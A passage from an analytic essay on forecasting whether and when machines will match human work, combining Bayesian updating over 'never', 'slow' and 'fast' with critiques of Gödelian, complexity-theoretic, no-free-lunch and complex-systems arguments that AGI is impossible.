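The middle column follows from the same updating rule. Here q is the initial 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere, and S is the share of drawers still unopened. After seven empty drawers, S is 1/8, so the chance that the letter is not in the desk has risen to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/8), or two-thirds. But the eighth drawer is now more than three times as likely to hold the letter as the first drawer was before it was opened.

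In Davidson's model, by contrast, every failed year lowers the chance for the next year. The two cases differ because the desk has a known number of drawers. Falk and colleagues also describe a traveller at a bus stop late at night, who knows that buses come every half hour if they are still running. She starts out 60% confident that a bus will come, and after waiting 25 minutes she is only 20% confident. If she didn't know whether buses came every half hour or every six hours, she would learn much less from the wait about whether the service had ended.

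AI research resembles the desk, rather than the unknown timetable, only if someone can list the places left to look. Davidson tries to make such a list by supposing that the computing needed to develop AGI lies between the amount that would run a human brain for a few weeks and the amount that evolution used to produce brains, a span of about twenty powers of ten. He gives each power of ten a 4% chance and reserves the remaining 20% for needing more than evolution used. When he wrote, developers had passed 2.7 of the twenty. By the desk formula, that raised the chance for the next power of ten to about 4.5%, and the chance of needing more than evolution used to about 22%. Even that 22% isn't a probability of "never", because somebody might eventually use more computing than evolution did.

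Researchers can be right to keep searching even as "never" becomes more probable. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who chooses in each period which of several projects to fund, knowing that at most one can succeed. If the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed. Continued investment in AI is therefore weak evidence that investors are confident of success.

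### Adding "slow" as a third hypothesis

A single S for everything other than "never" hides the most important comparison here, because "eventually" includes both success within a few decades and success in the distant future. The failure so far affects the probabilities of these two cases very differently, so the forecaster can give each its own prior and its own S.

Suppose a forecaster starts with 10% on "never", 45% on "slow" and 45% on "fast" (all inputs here are invented). The chance of no success by today is 1 under "never", 0.9 under "slow" and 0.2 under "fast". Multiplying each prior by its chance gives 0.1, 0.405 and 0.09, which add up to 0.595. Dividing each product by that total gives updated beliefs of 17% for "never", 68% for "slow" and 15% for "fast".

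Most of the belief taken from "fast" went to "slow". "Never" also gained, but the ratio of "slow" to "never" fell only slightly, from 4.5 to 4.05, because failure so far is nearly as probable under "slow" as under "never". A sceptic who points to seventy years of disappointment therefore has a fair argument against people who expected success in twenty, but hardly any argument for "never" over "slow".

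Now suppose that AI reaches a milestone, such as doing a kind of paid work that many people thought was beyond it. The forecaster had given such a milestone a 5% chance of occurring by now under "never", 20% under "slow" and 60% under "fast". Multiplying again and dividing by the new total gives about 4% for "never", 58% for "slow" and 39% for "fast" (these add up to 101% because of rounding).

| | Never | Slow | Fast |
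|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Chance of no success so far | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| After the failure so far | 16.8% | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| Chance of the milestone | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After the milestone | 3.6% | 57.9% | 38.6% |

The milestone cut the odds of "never" relative to "slow" to a quarter of what they were, which the years of failure could not do. But that result depends entirely on the probabilities assigned to the milestone, 0.05 under "never" and 0.2 under "slow". People who choose such numbers after seeing the milestone can get almost any answer they like, so it is much better to write them down beforehand. A critic who said in 2020 that no machine would ever produce original mathematics had set a very low probability for it under "never", and can't justify raising that number just because machines have since done it.

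### Which kind of "never"?

The 0.05 is also too crude, because it combines different reasons why the event might never happen. Suppose that half of the forecaster's original 10% was for an in-principle barrier, such as a theorem that rules out a certain kind of machine judgment, and half was for permanent prevention by law or catastrophe. If the milestone requires that kind of judgment, the chance of reaching it under the barrier might be 0.01, allowing for some error about what the theorem covers. Under prevention, the chance might be 0.3. It should fall between the chances for "slow" and "fast", because laws that stop the last steps towards full automation needn't stop the earlier ones.

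With these invented numbers, the probability of a barrier falls from 8.4% before the milestone to 0.3% after it, while the probability of prevention rises from 8.4% to 10%. The total for "never" ends at about 10%, almost all of it from prevention. An impressive machine is strong evidence against a barrier, but it provides very little evidence about whether a government in 2060 will allow such machines to run a hospital. It might even make a ban more likely by alarming people.

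A milestone is evidence against a barrier only if that barrier would have prevented it, so progress in mathematics is weak evidence about whether robots could work as nurses. For someone who believes that machines will always cost more than people, the relevant milestone is a machine that does the same work for less.

In one of his models, Davidson treats AGI as several abilities and assumes that success with one is no evidence about the others. Applying Laplace's rule to each ability separately, he finds that if one is still missing after 64 years, there is a 20% chance of completing the set by 2036 and a 61% chance by 2120. If three are missing, the chances are 0.8% and 22%. These figures are the same whether machines have mastered none of the other abilities or 997 of them. So a sceptic can accept a long list of successes and still expect a very long wait, provided that the remaining abilities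 are unrelated to those already achieved. Davidson calls this assumption fairly unrealistic, and one general method that produces many abilities is evidence against it. Even if it holds, every missing ability in his model arrives eventually, so the model supports "slow" rather than "never".

### What cure models can and can't separate

Medical statisticians have a related problem. After treatment for cancer, some patients relapse and others never will. *Cure models* describe a population that mixes the two. If π is the share of patients who are cured and U(t) is the chance that an uncured patient has not relapsed by time t, the share of all patients who have not relapsed is

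R(t) = π + (1 − π)U(t).

As time passes, U(t) falls to zero and R(t) levels off at π. *On estimating the time to statistical cure* gives the formula in this form for deaths from a disease. The formula has the same structure as the forecasting curve that levels off at 1 − q, with π in place of q.

The plateau becomes visible with enough patients and time. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* reports that in melanoma trials run by the American cancer research group ECOG, the curve for relapse-free survival flattens after about five years. Other diseases need longer follow-up. *Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma With CHOP and Anti-CD20 Therapy* followed patients for fifteen years before estimating how many were cured, and repeated the analysis with different cut-off dates to check the estimate.

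Before the survival curve reaches its plateau, nobody can tell a cured patient from an uncured one who hasn't relapsed yet. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* states that the height of the plateau estimates the cured share only if the study has lasted long enough for late relapses to show up. *No cure for cure models* is more pessimistic. It says that drawing conclusions about what happens at infinity from the end of the curve "seems wishful thinking", because few patients remain under observation by then, and so the part of the curve needed to establish a cure is the hardest to estimate.

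Unlike the doctors, who have thousands of patients, forecasters of AI have only one history, and the event has not occurred in it. Other ambitious research goals could stand in for the patients, and Davidson suggests compiling lists of them to find out how often fields reach their central aims. But an unachieved goal on such a list might also be impossible or merely late, and someone would still have to argue that AGI resembles the other goals.

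In Davidson's figures, "slow" can be hard to distinguish from "never" for human purposes. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, AGI is certain to arrive eventually if it is possible, but there is a 33% chance that it takes more than 600 years of effort and a 20% chance that it takes more than 1,200. The tail is longer in a version that counts growth in total research effort. If the number of researchers grows at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, there is a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years.

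Waiting for the answer is therefore impractical if the tail is long. In the 1/300 model with a 20% prior on "impossible", continued failure alone would raise that probability to 50% only after 897 years, in 2853, and to 90% after more than ten thousand.

A plateau in progress could provide evidence much faster. If researchers, computing and money kept increasing for decades while AI stopped getting better at paid work, that would be far more likely under a fundamental barrier than under slow, steady progress. The inputs would have to keep growing, because a practical barrier such as a lack of money could also halt progress. The plateau would also have to last longer than the pauses expected during slow progress, so two or three poor years would not be enough.

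### Is the method any good?

The most obvious objection is that yearly trials are arbitrary. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91% if a trial lasts one year, 83% if it lasts two, and over 99% if it lasts a month. A sensible forecast should not depend on the length of a trial. Davidson therefore proposes choosing the first-trial probability and the trial length together. For example, a forecaster who gives the first twenty years a 10% chance of success will get almost the same result whether she divides them into years or months.

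That deals with the length of the trial, but not with the choice of what to count. Davidson also defines trials by growth in research effort and by growth in the computing used for the largest systems. The 20% prior on "impossible" then becomes 28% in his middle case for research effort. For computing, it ranges from 22% to 50%, depending on how much he assumes computing matters and when he starts to count. The highest figures come from versions in which the huge growth in computing should probably have produced AGI already. I don't think any formula can remove this sensitivity to what is counted, which is a weakness of the method, because the forecaster has to decide what drives progress before she can say how surprising failure is.

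A critic in the comments on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the approach useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" to assign a probability to. Research certainly isn't a series of independent attempts. Nobody had a serious chance of building AGI in 1957, and later work builds on earlier work. Davidson tested this by modelling AGI as ten steps that must happen in order, while keeping the total chance over the first century the same as in the simple model. The yearly chance then begins near zero, overtakes the simple model's after about fifty years, and stays within a factor of two of it afterwards.

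The two models agree because neither contains any information about how many steps remain. A forecaster who has good reason to think that five hard steps are left should depart from both. However, the correction makes the record even weaker evidence for "never". If success was nearly impossible in the early decades, failure then was unsurprising, so S is larger.

A single probability can also hide how much the forecaster knows. She might give even odds to a coin she has tossed ten thousand times and to one she has never seen. Her 20% on "never" might come from long study of the proposed barriers or from a guess. She can partly address this by spreading belief over several models and updating their weights on the record. Davidson gives equal initial weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, and 64 years without AGI change the weights to about 7%, 36% and 56%. Averaging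 the models still produces a single number, so she should publish the range as well. Davidson's range for AGI by 2100 is 5% to 35%.

Publishing the prior next to the posterior is also worthwhile. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, somebody who begins with 5% on "impossible" ends with 6%, and somebody who begins with 50% ends with 55%. Counting years without success won't settle a disagreement this large, so these two people have to argue about the barriers themselves.

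### When the difference matters

Many decisions don't require distinguishing "never" from "slow". A 25-year-old thinking of becoming a nurse will probably retire around 2070. She needs to know how likely machines are to take over the job before then, but whether they do so in 2110 or never makes no difference to her. The same goes for a hospital planning a building to last forty years, or a government setting the next decade's training budget. None of them would act differently depending on how the remaining 20% in LEAP's forecast is divided between "after 2100" and "never".

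The division matters when the costs or benefits reach into the next century. Suppose a sceptic rules out full automation before 2100 and is deciding whether to support a programme that costs 1 unit now and saves society 20 units when automation arrives. If she discounts future benefits at 3% a year, 20 units in 2101 are worth about 2.2 units today, so the programme is worth its cost only if she assigns "slow" a probability above about 46%. She should support it if she puts 70% on "slow" and 30% on "never", but not if those probabilities are reversed. At higher discount rates the distinction soon stops mattering, because benefits that late are worth very little today.

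Someone who distrusts her probabilities might instead choose the action whose worst regret is smallest. If she pays and automation never comes, she regrets 1 unit. If she doesn't pay and it comes in 2101, she regrets missing a net gain of 1.2 units. She should therefore pay under this rule, even at 30% "slow". The rule is cautious, but it doesn't use the probabilities, and a slightly lower estimate of the savings would reverse the choice.

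Research funders also need to separate "never" from "slow". If a theorem rules out full automation, a programme aimed directly at it can't succeed, though it may produce useful things along the way. If full automation is possible but far off, groundwork done now could bring it closer. An in-principle barrier would be good news for anyone who fears full automation, because nobody would have to maintain it. A legal ban would last only if current and future legislators kept it in force, so they can't treat a forecast of "never" that depends on such a ban as a reason to do nothing.

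## Is there a proof that machines cannot match human intelligence?

A valid proof that no machine could do some part of human work would justify answering "never", whatever AI achieved elsewhere. Several authors believe they have such a proof. The theorems they start from are mostly sound, but are about formal systems, programs or probability distributions. Each author has to add a premise to connect the theorems to AI and people, and most of the problems are in these premises.

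Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptics' arguments by what they hold to be impossible. Some sceptics claim that human-level language is uncomputable, so no program could produce it, however long it ran. Others claim that any such program would take impossibly long to run, or that a fast program exists but could not be found with any feasible amount of training data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of the arguments are really about learning, and that even those precise enough to formalize are far from proof. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also argue that AGI is impossible, but on the grounds that the systems engineers would have to model are too complex.

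Each of the theorems is worth checking for two weaknesses. If it limits people as much as machines, it can't show that people will stay ahead. If it is about the worst case among all possible problems, it may not apply to the problems that employers pay people to solve.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

A *formal system* is a set of axioms with rules of proof that a computer could check step by step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic is incomplete, meaning there are statements about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

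Gödel assigned numbers to statements and proofs, so that claims about what a formal system can prove became claims about numbers. He then built a statement, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists. That is the negation of G, so the system would contradict itself. If the system is consistent, then, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

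The Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1959, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a program can prove everything a certain mathematician can. The program amounts to a formal system, so it has a Gödel statement that it can't prove. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true. So she can do something the program can't, which contradicts the assumption. Since the same reasoning applies to any program, Lucas and Penrose conclude that no program can match her.

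The added premise is that she knows the program is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system itself can normally prove this conditional statement. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that a program equivalent to her own mathematical reasoning never contradicts itself, and people don't know this about themselves. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years on axioms meant to give arithmetic a secure foundation, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction.

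Penrose replied that such mistakes don't matter because mathematicians can correct them. In his view, only the "unassailable" truths that remain after correction count. But machines can also correct their errors. The mathematician would also need to know that this corrected body of truths is consistent, and she has no proof of that either.

People run into similar limits. Lucas can't consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everyone else can see that it is true. His defenders answer that he can recognize its truth without asserting it. A machine can do something comparable by adopting G as a new axiom, though the enlarged system then has a new Gödel statement.

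So Gödel's theorem allows human reasoning to be produced by a program, provided that the program is either inconsistent or unable to prove its own consistency. Most logicians and philosophers think the Lucas–Penrose argument fails, though they disagree about which step is wrong. Penrose still holds that no program produces human reasoning, and he has suggested that the brain uses a quantum process that no computer could reproduce. Even if he is right, that would rule out only ordinary computers, and the HLMI and FAOL tests allow any machine, including one that uses the same physical process.

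No employer pays people to establish the truth of the Gödel statement of a program that describes their own minds. The argument therefore matters economically only if ordinary mathematical insight also depends on something beyond computation, as Penrose believes. If it did, we would expect computers to fail at deep and original mathematics.

### AI's mathematical results in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Under that conjecture, a map built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind whenever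 a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, again produced with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were resolved. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the analysis found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

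These results are strong evidence against the view that original mathematics requires a faculty beyond computation, because the models run on digital computers. The models also did not work by trying every possibility. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Blind search is also hopeless for long proofs, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10<sup>1699</sup> strings of 1,000 symbols, and almost none of them are proofs.

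*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* disputes the impression that automation is about to transform mathematics. It accepts that computers may routinely check proofs and explore conjectures, but argues that settling recognized open questions is inherently difficult. That may well be true, but human mathematicians face the same difficulty, and machines have still settled many such questions in half a year.

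None of this refutes Penrose's argument from Gödel. The argument concerns a statement that the system can't prove, so an AI doesn't contradict it by proving a theorem. His logic always allowed a computer to prove the Riemann hypothesis, since a program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually find one if one exists. He could also maintain that a machine proves theorems without the conscious understanding that he considers essential to insight. The results of 2026 don't settle whether he is right, but a company that needs a proof has little reason to pay more for one produced with conscious understanding.

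### Can anyone find the right program?

According to a newer argument, a program could think like a person, but no one could find such a program. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build human-like AI by learning from examples of human behavior. Her advantages are that her data contain no errors, she can use any present or future learning method, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist.

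They call her problem *AI-by-Learning*. Each example pairs a situation s with a behavior b, both written as strings of binary digits, and a situation has at most n digits. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B<sub>s</sub> contains the ones that people might show in situation s. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D and has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, for which

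Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. Ingenia only has to find such a program with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed d. Suppose n is 10,000, the behavior is a yes or a no, and only one of them is human-like. With a margin of 1/n, the program passes if it is right 50.01% of the time.

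Van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove that no efficient method can achieve even this, where "efficient" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of n. They start from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets random examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and a promise that either some short, fast program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means roughly that a fast solution to it would give a fast solution to every problem whose answers are easy to check.

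Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could run it several times on examples from the puzzle and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If a perfect short program exists, at least one of the resulting programs will very probably beat chance by a measurable margin, and if no short program beats chance, none of them will. She could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that puzzle is intractable, AI-by-Learning is intractable too.

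Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources needed become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life. They expect AI systems of the next few decades to be "decoys" that look human in casual tests and fail rigorous ones. They extend their argument to single capacities such as language and perception, and they argue that building a mind piece by piece would not avoid the problem, because assembling the pieces would also be intractable. If they are right, human-like AI is possible in principle but can never be achieved in practice by learning from data.

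### The rebuttal

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof changes the meaning of D. At first, D stands for the distribution of human behavior. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, and the appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method can learn everything that a short, fast program can do. Computer scientists have known this in broad terms since the 1980s, and it doesn't imply that no method can learn human behavior.

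If the proof did apply to human behavior, it would also apply to much easier tasks. Guerzhoy replaces human behavior with ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and finds that the mathematics still holds. But computers learned to classify those photographs over a decade ago. The proof would also imply that learning to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium gray is intractable.

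He argues that the proof treats a worst-case result as if it applied to a particular case. Deciding whether a logical formula has a solution is NP-hard in general, but easy when every clause has only two terms. For any single distribution that a short program can reproduce, a fast method trivially exists, which is to ignore the data and print that program. Nobody knows which program to print for human behavior, but the theorem doesn't show how hard it would be to find.

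Human behavior is also far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs of the world have much regular structure. A learning method can have *inductive biases*, built-in preferences for certain kinds of pattern, that suit this structure. For example, the type of neural network that succeeded on ImageNet has a design that happens to suit natural images. Guerzhoy allows that nobody may ever find the right biases for AGI, but knows of no proof that they can't be found.

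A defender of the argument could point out that people can carry out algorithms whose outputs are nearly impossible to predict. For instance, no amount of training would teach a machine to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret, random key, but no human observer could predict them either. And when people work through an algorithm with pen and paper, the training data can include the intermediate steps, which may make the learning problem much easier.

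Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, since real engineers work with messier data than Ingenia does. But they also made her problem harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution, when it only needs to work for human behavior, so the result doesn't bound the real problem. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved the opposite, and that learning human behavior could still turn out to be intractable. His rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper.

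The theorem also depends on the unproven assumption that problems whose answers are easy to check can be hard to solve. Most computer scientists believe this, and whether it is true is the question known as *P versus NP*. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) still treats the question as open and discusses whether AI might settle it. Guerzhoy points to an awkward consequence for sceptics who regard people as physical beings. If no physical process could efficiently produce a creature with human-level language, then either P equals NP or people arose on Earth by an exponentially unlikely accident.

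A child who grows up watching adults also learns from examples of human behavior. If the theorem ruled out such learning, it would rule out the child's too, unless she was born with helpful biases, and engineers can build biases into machines. A language model's basic training is to predict the next word in text that people wrote, and it does this far better than chance over long and varied texts. Predicting text isn't the whole of human behavior, but this performance is well above the sort of threshold that Ingenia supposedly can't reach.

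Another problem is that Ingenia is trying to copy people, whereas most employers want good work at a low price. A machine could do a bookkeeper's job very well while making different mistakes from a human bookkeeper and calculating the totals in a different way. A proof that nobody can closely imitate human behavior would rule out such a machine only if imitation were the only way to build one.

### No free lunch and unavoidable errors

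The *no-free-lunch theorems* concern learning from examples in general. In their simplest form, they state that if every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on inputs they haven't seen.

Suppose a hidden rule labels each of the eight possible three-digit binary inputs yes or no. A learner sees the labels of six inputs and has to guess the other two. Four rules fit what it has seen, one for each way of labeling the remaining pair. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both labels right under one of those rules, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last. Every learner therefore averages 50% across these four rules.

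Nearly all possible rules are patternless, so the problems of working life are not a fair sample of them. A sceptic would have to assume that they are to derive a limit on AI from the theorems. If patients responded to drugs according to a rule drawn at random, a nurse's experience would be worthless, and so would medical school. The theorems limit people exactly as much as machines, and they concern an average over problems that almost nobody has. Guerzhoy notes that they are compatible with a good model existing for any particular computable rule.

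Other theorems establish that language models must sometimes *hallucinate*, or state falsehoods as if they were true. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) cites one by Xu and colleagues (2024), which holds within a certain formal model. Such proofs usually take any list of models that a computer could generate and construct an answer key that differs from the first model's answer on question one, the second model's answer on question two, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

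The theorem would rule out human-level machines only if one guaranteed error disqualified a worker. That standard would disqualify people too, because anyone who answers every question, human or machine, can be made to get one wrong if somebody writes the answer key after seeing the answers. HLMI requires machines to do better work than people, and people make plenty of errors. The theorem doesn't show how often a model would be wrong on the questions that customers or patients ask, and a model could rarely err on those even though it is certain to fail on the contrived ones.

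The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about the *frame problem* has a similar weakness. When something happens, a thinker has to work out which of her beliefs need to change. If a delivery is late, a warehouse manager has to revise the afternoon's schedule but not her belief about where the loading dock is. In general this problem is computationally intractable, and Fodor considered it a serious obstacle to explaining thought as computation. But as Guerzhoy points out, nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. The manager uses rules of thumb and sometimes overlooks something, and a machine that did the same slightly more reliably would be a better manager.

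### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Hallucination proofs usually concern systems that have to answer. Panigrahy and Sharan allow an AI system to reply "don't know", and they still find a limit. Their theorem uses three strict definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if, on every instance of a task, it either answers correctly or abstains.
- A system is *trusted* by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
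- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has a better than zero chance of solving that instance too.

The paper proves that no system can have all three properties. The proof covers checking programs, planning, and working out whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

A program is called well-behaved here if it always stops. Let A be an AI system that checks whether programs are well-behaved, and suppose for simplicity that A always gives the same reply to the same input and never runs forever. We can then write a program that runs A on the program's own code, loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved", and stops at once if A outputs anything else.

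An accurate A can't output "well-behaved", because the program would then run forever and A would be wrong. It can't output "not well-behaved" either, because the program would then stop. So A has to abstain, which means the program stops and is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to the right answer, but A can't give it. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that use randomness or might never finish. They also prove a similar limit for calibrated systems, which give probabilities that match how often programs stop.

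This resembles the Lucas–Penrose argument but avoids its gap, which was that the mathematician had to know that a program was consistent. Here, people only assume that A is accurate, and the theorem is about what follows if they are right. The conclusion is narrower in return, because Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people can outdo every AI system. Their result doesn't rule out systems that lack one of the three properties, or that have it only in a looser sense.

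The theorem also applies to people. Suppose the program sends its own code to a programmer called Alice, who always replies eventually. The program loops forever if she replies "well-behaved" and stops otherwise. If Alice is perfectly accurate, she has to abstain. Her colleague Bob, who trusts her, can work out that the program will stop. By the third definition, Alice lacks human-level reasoning, even though she is human. A second AI system that assumed the first was accurate could do what Bob does. The advantage comes from reasoning about the trusted party from outside, which either a person or a machine can do.

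Although HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, a single unsolvable instance is not enough to block it. The task here is checking programs, and a firm judges a program checker on the programs it needs to check. Software that verified all of the firm's products and abstained on one self-referential puzzle would still beat the firm's human engineers. Most employers don't need perfect accuracy either. They already rely on accountants, surgeons and pilots who are sometimes wrong, and a machine with a lower error rate at a lower price would meet the economic test without being accurate in the theorem's sense.

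Majumdar, who argues that "human-level intelligence" has no definite meaning, also offers a theorem that no computable procedure can correctly determine, for every system, whether it is an AGI. Majumdar concludes that an AI could not certify itself, which would rule out any self-improvement scheme that depended on such certificates. But a system can have an ability that no procedure can infallibly certify. Hospitals, for example, have no infallible way to identify good nurses, so they check qualifications, call references and watch how new recruits do on the ward.

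## Is human work too complex and unwritten for machines to learn?

Even if no theorem rules out machine intelligence, ordinary work might be too irregular to model, or might depend on skills that nobody can put into words. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the boldest argument from irregularity, concluding that AGI will never exist. The argument from unwritten skill is older, and its best-known advocates were mostly thinking of one way of programming computers.

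### People as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that for mathematical reasons AI cannot equal human intelligence. They distinguish *logic systems*, which explicit equations can model, from *complex systems*, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, respond to context and have no fixed range of possible states. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, counts the solar system, a car and the Chernobyl power station in normal operation as non-complex. His examples of complex systems include every organism, every family, the New York Stock Exchange, and Chernobyl from the power surge on 26 April 1986 onward.

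One argument holds that every algorithm a computer runs implements a mathematical model, and that mathematics can model complex systems only partly and for limited purposes. Human intelligence is the product of such a system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings, so on this argument no computer, however fast, could reproduce what people do in open-ended situations. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) accept that computers can emulate parts of the mind, much as a forecast emulates parts of the weather, and they don't believe that minds contain anything non-physical. *Why machines will still not rule the world* allows that a computer might simulate a complex system if somebody supplied its equations and starting state, but denies that anyone could ever obtain them.

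### The gamble

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is *ergodic* if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at a great many cases at once. In a still bottle of water, a single molecule eventually wanders everywhere, so its history resembles a snapshot of all the molecules. For a quantity X that changes over time, the condition is

lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt = E[X],

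where the left side is the average over one history and E[X] is the average across all possible histories. If a process is not ergodic, one history can be a poor guide to the others.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, so she loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

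If everyone starts with $100, the results are:

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 | 25% |
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

The average rises because a few very lucky players become enormously rich. Someone who knew only the average would advise everyone to play, and most players would be ruined.

### From non-ergodic data to failed learning

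A learning system adjusts itself to make few errors on its training examples. Its average error on n examples is

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>),

where f(x<sub>i</sub>) is its answer to example i, y<sub>i</sub> is the right answer, and ℓ measures how bad the difference is. An employer cares about R, the expected error on future cases. Statistical theory can guarantee that R̂ is close to R, given enough examples, but only if the future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution will always be different by the time anyone uses the system. The guarantee then disappears, however well the system did in testing.

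The gamble exposes a gap in this reasoning. It is non-ergodic, but its rule never changes, so a program could learn the two factors and the odds from a few hundred rounds and correctly advise a player not to play. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and say that the example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But their argument then depends mostly on human life having too few recurrent patterns to learn from, rather than on ergodicity. Human life has a great many such patterns, since invoices resemble other invoices and most night shifts on a ward resemble earlier ones.

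A missing guarantee also doesn't prove that a system will fail. Suppose that software for handling insurance claims makes errors on 2% of familiar claims, and that 10% of next year's claims are of a kind it has never handled. Its overall error rate could range from 1.8%, if it gets all the new claims right, to 11.8%, if it gets them all wrong. The software would do better than a human claims handler who errs on 5% of all claims if it got fewer than about a third of the new ones wrong, but only a trial could show whether it does.

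No theorem guarantees the claims handler's performance either. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that people also act on incomplete models of the world, and sees no reason why a machine couldn't do the same, imperfectly. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence means. But a nurse facing an unfamiliar patient has prepared through years of schooling and supervised practice. Their answer also doesn't explain why a brain can do this and a machine can't, beyond asserting that the brain isn't a computer.

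Simon (2023), reviewing the book's first edition, called its main argument original. He has also argued to Landgrebe and Smith that people don't cope with the world if coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of every complex system in it. But if coping means anything less, he said, a computer might manage it without such a model. Landgrebe and Smith replied that he was attacking his own argument, not theirs, which leaves open the possibility that a computer could cope without such models.

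### Doing the job without copying the person

A machine doesn't have to imitate a person to do her job, so it may not need a model of the whole person. Rapaport says that many AI researchers, if not most, aim only to get the same results as people. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport asks instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, which is closer to how an economic test would judge them.

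Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are demanding perfection. They say nobody can model a complex system well enough to engineer its behavior, even when that system is a foraging parrot that solves a new problem without trial and error. But they accept that language models are partial models of a complex system and produce mostly correct syntax. Finding out how much paid work partial models can do therefore requires experiments.

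They also argue that approximations of complex systems must fail because their errors grow exponentially. That would be a serious problem for predicting the state of a hospital ward a month ahead. But a nurse mostly checks on the patient again an hour later, and a machine could do that too. Weather forecasters limit the same problem by starting each forecast from new observations.

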